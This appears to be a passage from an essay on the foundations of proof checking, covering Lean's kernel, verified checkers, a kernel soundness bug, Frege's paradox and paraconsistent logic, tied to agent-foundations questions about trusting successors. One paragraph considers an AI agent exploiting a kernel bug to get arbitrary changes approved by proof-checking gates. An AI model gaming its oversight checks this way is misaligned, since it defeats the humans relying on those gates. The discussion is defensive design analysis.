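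Some of the statements that ZFC can't settle are about quite small programs. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) with n internal states can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. Aaronson reports a proof by Elliot Glazer that ZFC can't determine BB(230). The usual way to prove such a result is to build a machine with that many states that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC or a stronger theory. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(230), it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never halts. ZFC would then have proved its own consistency. The machine that explodes if it finds a contradiction could be about this small.

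Consistency can't be settled in the same way as the other hypotheses, but it is enough to make the results about them reliable. If an L-function had a misplaced zero, a sufficiently precise calculation could confirm it. If OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT didn't work, it would give the wrong answer or take too long on some particular puzzle. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture translates one kind of problem into another, and a faulty translation would fail on some particular input. So once someone writes out the algorithms and their time limits, all three results are Π1 statements. By Hilbert's argument, they are true if the theory that proves them is consistent. Miller's test therefore gives correct answers if Lean's type theory is consistent, even if that theory implies some false statements about infinite sets.

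### What a certificate depends on

The mathematician Thomas Hales led the project that produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hardly anyone could carry out such a check by hand, so a certificate from Lean is only as good as the things it depends on:

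- *The statement.* Lean can confirm that a proof proves a certain formula, but people have to confirm that the formula means what they think it means.
- *The kernel.* It has to apply Lean's rules without mistakes.
- *The compiler and the computer* that turn the kernel's code into actions.
- *The type theory.* If the rules that the kernel enforces are inconsistent, a perfect kernel will approve false theorems.

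Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that code written by an AI needs some tests before the certificate is worth much, and that often nobody has run these tests systematically. The OpenAI release of October 2026 contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

Many readers of the Riemann hypothesis proof depend on the certificate more than they might notice. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof. Its version of 22 November 2026 derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen further hypotheses, for which it refers to the Lean development or leaves the details for later. Someone who follows every page therefore knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the thirteen statements are, and trusts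 Lean for the rest.

In Lean's type theory, every statement is a type, a kind of collection, and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. The kernel checks that the proposed member belongs to it. The statement False is a type that should have no members, so a member of False would be Lean's version of a proof of 0 = 1. Types belong to larger types called universes, which form an endless sequence. An early type theory by Per Martin-Löf instead had a single type of all types, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it.

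To show that Lean's theory is consistent, logicians interpret its types as sets and its universes as sets whose sizes are strongly inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar also needed to assume that such cardinals exist. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, his earlier work proved Lean consistent from ZFC plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals for each n. Finitely many are enough for any single proof, because a proof uses only finitely many universes. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. So anyone who accepts a theorem about numbers because Lean checked it is relying on these large cardinals, even if the theorem has nothing to do with them.

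### Checkers with a proof of their own correctness

The proof that Lean's theory is consistent doesn't show that the program follows the theory. In the summer of 2026, Breitner first tried to address this by writing a checker that would justify each of its steps with a small proof in a simpler logic, set theory. Nobody would then have to trust the whole checker, only the logic that checked the small proofs. Breitner abandoned the design because the extra work made it too slow.

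Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept, so trusting it is like approving a successor. The abandoned checker was more like an assistant that hands over its proofs one at a time.

Con-leche is written in Lean, and Claude produced both the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some model in set theory. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove this without an extra assumption unless Lean is inconsistent, so the proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

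The result has the form "if this set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a contradiction". The Lean and Mathlib communities cited con-leche's verdict as one reason for their full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and described its guarantee as "relative to set theory". They did what an agent does under the conditional rule, but unlike the agent, they stated the condition openly, so other people can decide for themselves whether to accept it.

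Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Even then, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if con-leche had a flaw that the theorem's proof exploited, which is very unlikely by accident. The compiler is a separate risk, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages' compilers have the same bug.

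A verified checker may still be unable to check some proofs. Sutherland found that the versions of con-leche and con-ron shipped with Lean at the time declined to check the Riemann proof because the proof used a kind of definition they didn't support. The newest version of con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A checker that declines too often is inconvenient but safe, like an agent that does nothing when it finds no proof.

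### When the checkers accepted a contradiction

Breitner's work was a response to actual failures. The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with the help of AI, that Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the problem to the kernel, which dropped some parts of a complicated definition before checking that they made sense. The type theory was fine, and Lean's developers had a correction ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

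A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel was missing, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both flaws. The developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's mistake because it had copied that part of the design.

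In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the case as evidence against independent checkers. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no error that an independent checker had caught after a proof assistant's kernel had missed it. The search that followed partly answers him, because Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to help find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from people looking for bugs, not from a false theorem that someone had believed, but they show that Lean's kernel and nanoda mostly fail in different places.

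*Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, so there was little warning in Lean's earlier record. Lean 4 then changed the theory enough that the existing soundness proof no longer applied directly. An earlier version of *Lean4Lean* (2024) treats this as "a cautionary tale". A designer who lets an agent improve its own checker would face the same problem after every change.

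After the episode, mathematicians looked for the mistake rather than concluding that the Collatz conjecture is false, because they found a bug far more plausible than the theorem. An agent following the plain rule does not compare the two. The gates in Amin's stack of interpreters accept changes that come with a kernel-checked Lean proof, so a program that knew about the bug and could send definitions straight to an uncorrected kernel might have got any change approved. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, but a gate that doesn't trust the source of its proposals should be able to withstand an agent that tries.

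### When the axioms themselves are wrong

A bug in a kernel leaves the axioms intact, but Gottlob Frege's error was in an axiom. In the 1890s he set out to derive arithmetic from logic alone, using an axiom called Basic Law V. It implies that every property determines a class, the collection of things that have the property. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that don't belong to themselves. This class belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't, so Frege's system was inconsistent. The repair he added to his second volume turned out not to work.

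Frege's proofs of the basic laws of arithmetic could largely be salvaged, even though his axioms were inconsistent and an inconsistent system proves everything. He had used the faulty axiom, Basic Law V, mainly to derive what philosophers now call Hume's principle, that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off one to one. He then derived the basic laws of arithmetic from this principle with almost no further use of Basic Law V. Crispin Wright, who later proposed the notion of entitlement, argued in 1983 that Hume's principle could replace Basic Law V as the foundation. George Boolos then proved that the resulting system is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is consistent.

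Explosion means that any statement can be derived from inconsistent axioms, but Frege's work survived because he had derived results other than the contradiction. An agent has no reason to be so selective. Russell's contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, so an agent that tried short proofs first in Frege's system would find it quickly and could then justify any action.

Keeping track of assumptions makes recovery easier. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, researchers could tell which results had lost their support, because each theorem states the hypothesis as a condition. Lean can also list the axioms on which a theorem depends. If the axiom of choice were the source of a contradiction, the theorems that don't use it would be unaffected. But a flaw in the rules for types would affect everything Lean has checked. Adding "if Con(T)" to each theorem doesn't help with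 recovery, because if T is inconsistent, the condition fails for all of them.

Mathematicians briefly had to consider this possibility for PA in September 2011, when Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Nelson had long distrusted induction because it allows properties defined by reference to all the whole numbers, and he didn't think we could take those numbers as given. Within days, Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk each pointed out a mistake. Nelson's argument treated a certain bound as fixed, although the bound depends on the theory in question. He agreed and withdrew the claim on 1 October.

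If Nelson had been right that PA is inconsistent, mathematicians could still have done arithmetic. The contradiction would use only finitely many instances of induction, so they would have looked for a restriction that excluded some of them. Nelson had already worked out a very weak arithmetic of this kind, which keeps addition and multiplication but doesn't prove that 2^n exists for every number n. An agent that fell back on it would lose many proofs, including those that need a search through all 2^n combinations of n things to finish.

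Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who later worked on new foundations for mathematics, suggested in a 2010 lecture that mathematicians should learn to get reliable results from systems that might be inconsistent. In constructive type theories, a proof is also a kind of program. Voevodsky proposed finding a proof by any means the system allows, then running a separate procedure to test whether that proof is reliable. If the procedure finishes, the result can be trusted; otherwise one has to look for another proof. Girard's contradiction would fail such a test, because simplifying it as a program never ends.

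This works best for goals such as "eventually succeed", for which consistency wasn't enough. If the proof is sound, running it produces the step at which the machine succeeds, and a calculation can confirm that step. But to test a proof that a machine never does harm, one would have to run the proof for every future moment. Running even a single proof may take far too long, as in Weaver's case of the astronomically long derivation. An agent could use the test to avoid relying on Σ1-soundness, but it would still need some other reason to trust its proofs of safety.

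### Agents that tolerate contradictions

Another response is to use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't prove everything. One of the simplest is Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, in which a sentence may be true, false or both. The usual derivation of an arbitrary B from A and not-A first infers "A or B" from A, then infers B from "A or B" and not-A. In LP, the second step fails when A is both true and false and B is only false, because "A or B" and not-A are then both true but B isn't.

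An early draft in agent foundations applies this to agents that build successors. It describes PA*, a version of arithmetic with a truth predicate for all its own sentences and the axiom that "A is true" holds exactly when A does. In classical logic, the liar sentence would make every sentence provable in this theory. In PA*, the liar is both true and false, and most other sentences are unaffected. The author argues that an agent using PA* can therefore accept whatever a successor proves in PA*, without the Löbian obstacle.

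If so, Löb's theorem must fail in PA*, but the author couldn't pinpoint which step of its proof fails. A likely candidate is modus ponens, which the proof uses repeatedly. In LP, "if A, then B" means "not-A or B", so modus ponens is the same inference as the one that failed above, and the agent has to give it up. A stronger conditional can be added to the logic, but not one that allows the step from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B", because with that step the mock proof that Santa Claus exists works again.

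The agent also needs a new rule for acting. If it takes any action it has proved will work, it might take one that it has also proved won't. The draft suggests that the agent could notice the contradiction and hold back, but a commenter objected that nothing in the formal system would do this. The commenter suggested acting only if there is a proof that the action works and no proof that it doesn't, and the author agreed that paraconsistent agents need such a rule. But "there is no proof" is a Π1 statement, so no search can confirm it, and a parent would have to establish it for every action its successor might take. Another commenter asked for which goals, if any, a proof in the system guarantees success. A proof in a consistent theory does so for "never do harm", because a false theorem would lead to a contradiction. An agent that tolerates contradictions can't use this argument.

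Losing modus ponens and the inference from "A or B" and not-A to B is also a serious practical handicap. Suppose an agent knows that the exit is behind the left or the right door, then learns that it isn't behind the left one. In LP it can't conclude that the exit is on the right, because "the exit is on the left" might be both true and false. Paraconsistent logicians usually allow the inference when the sentences involved aren't contradictory. The agent may then go through the right door, but only if it assumes that what it knows about the left one is consistent.
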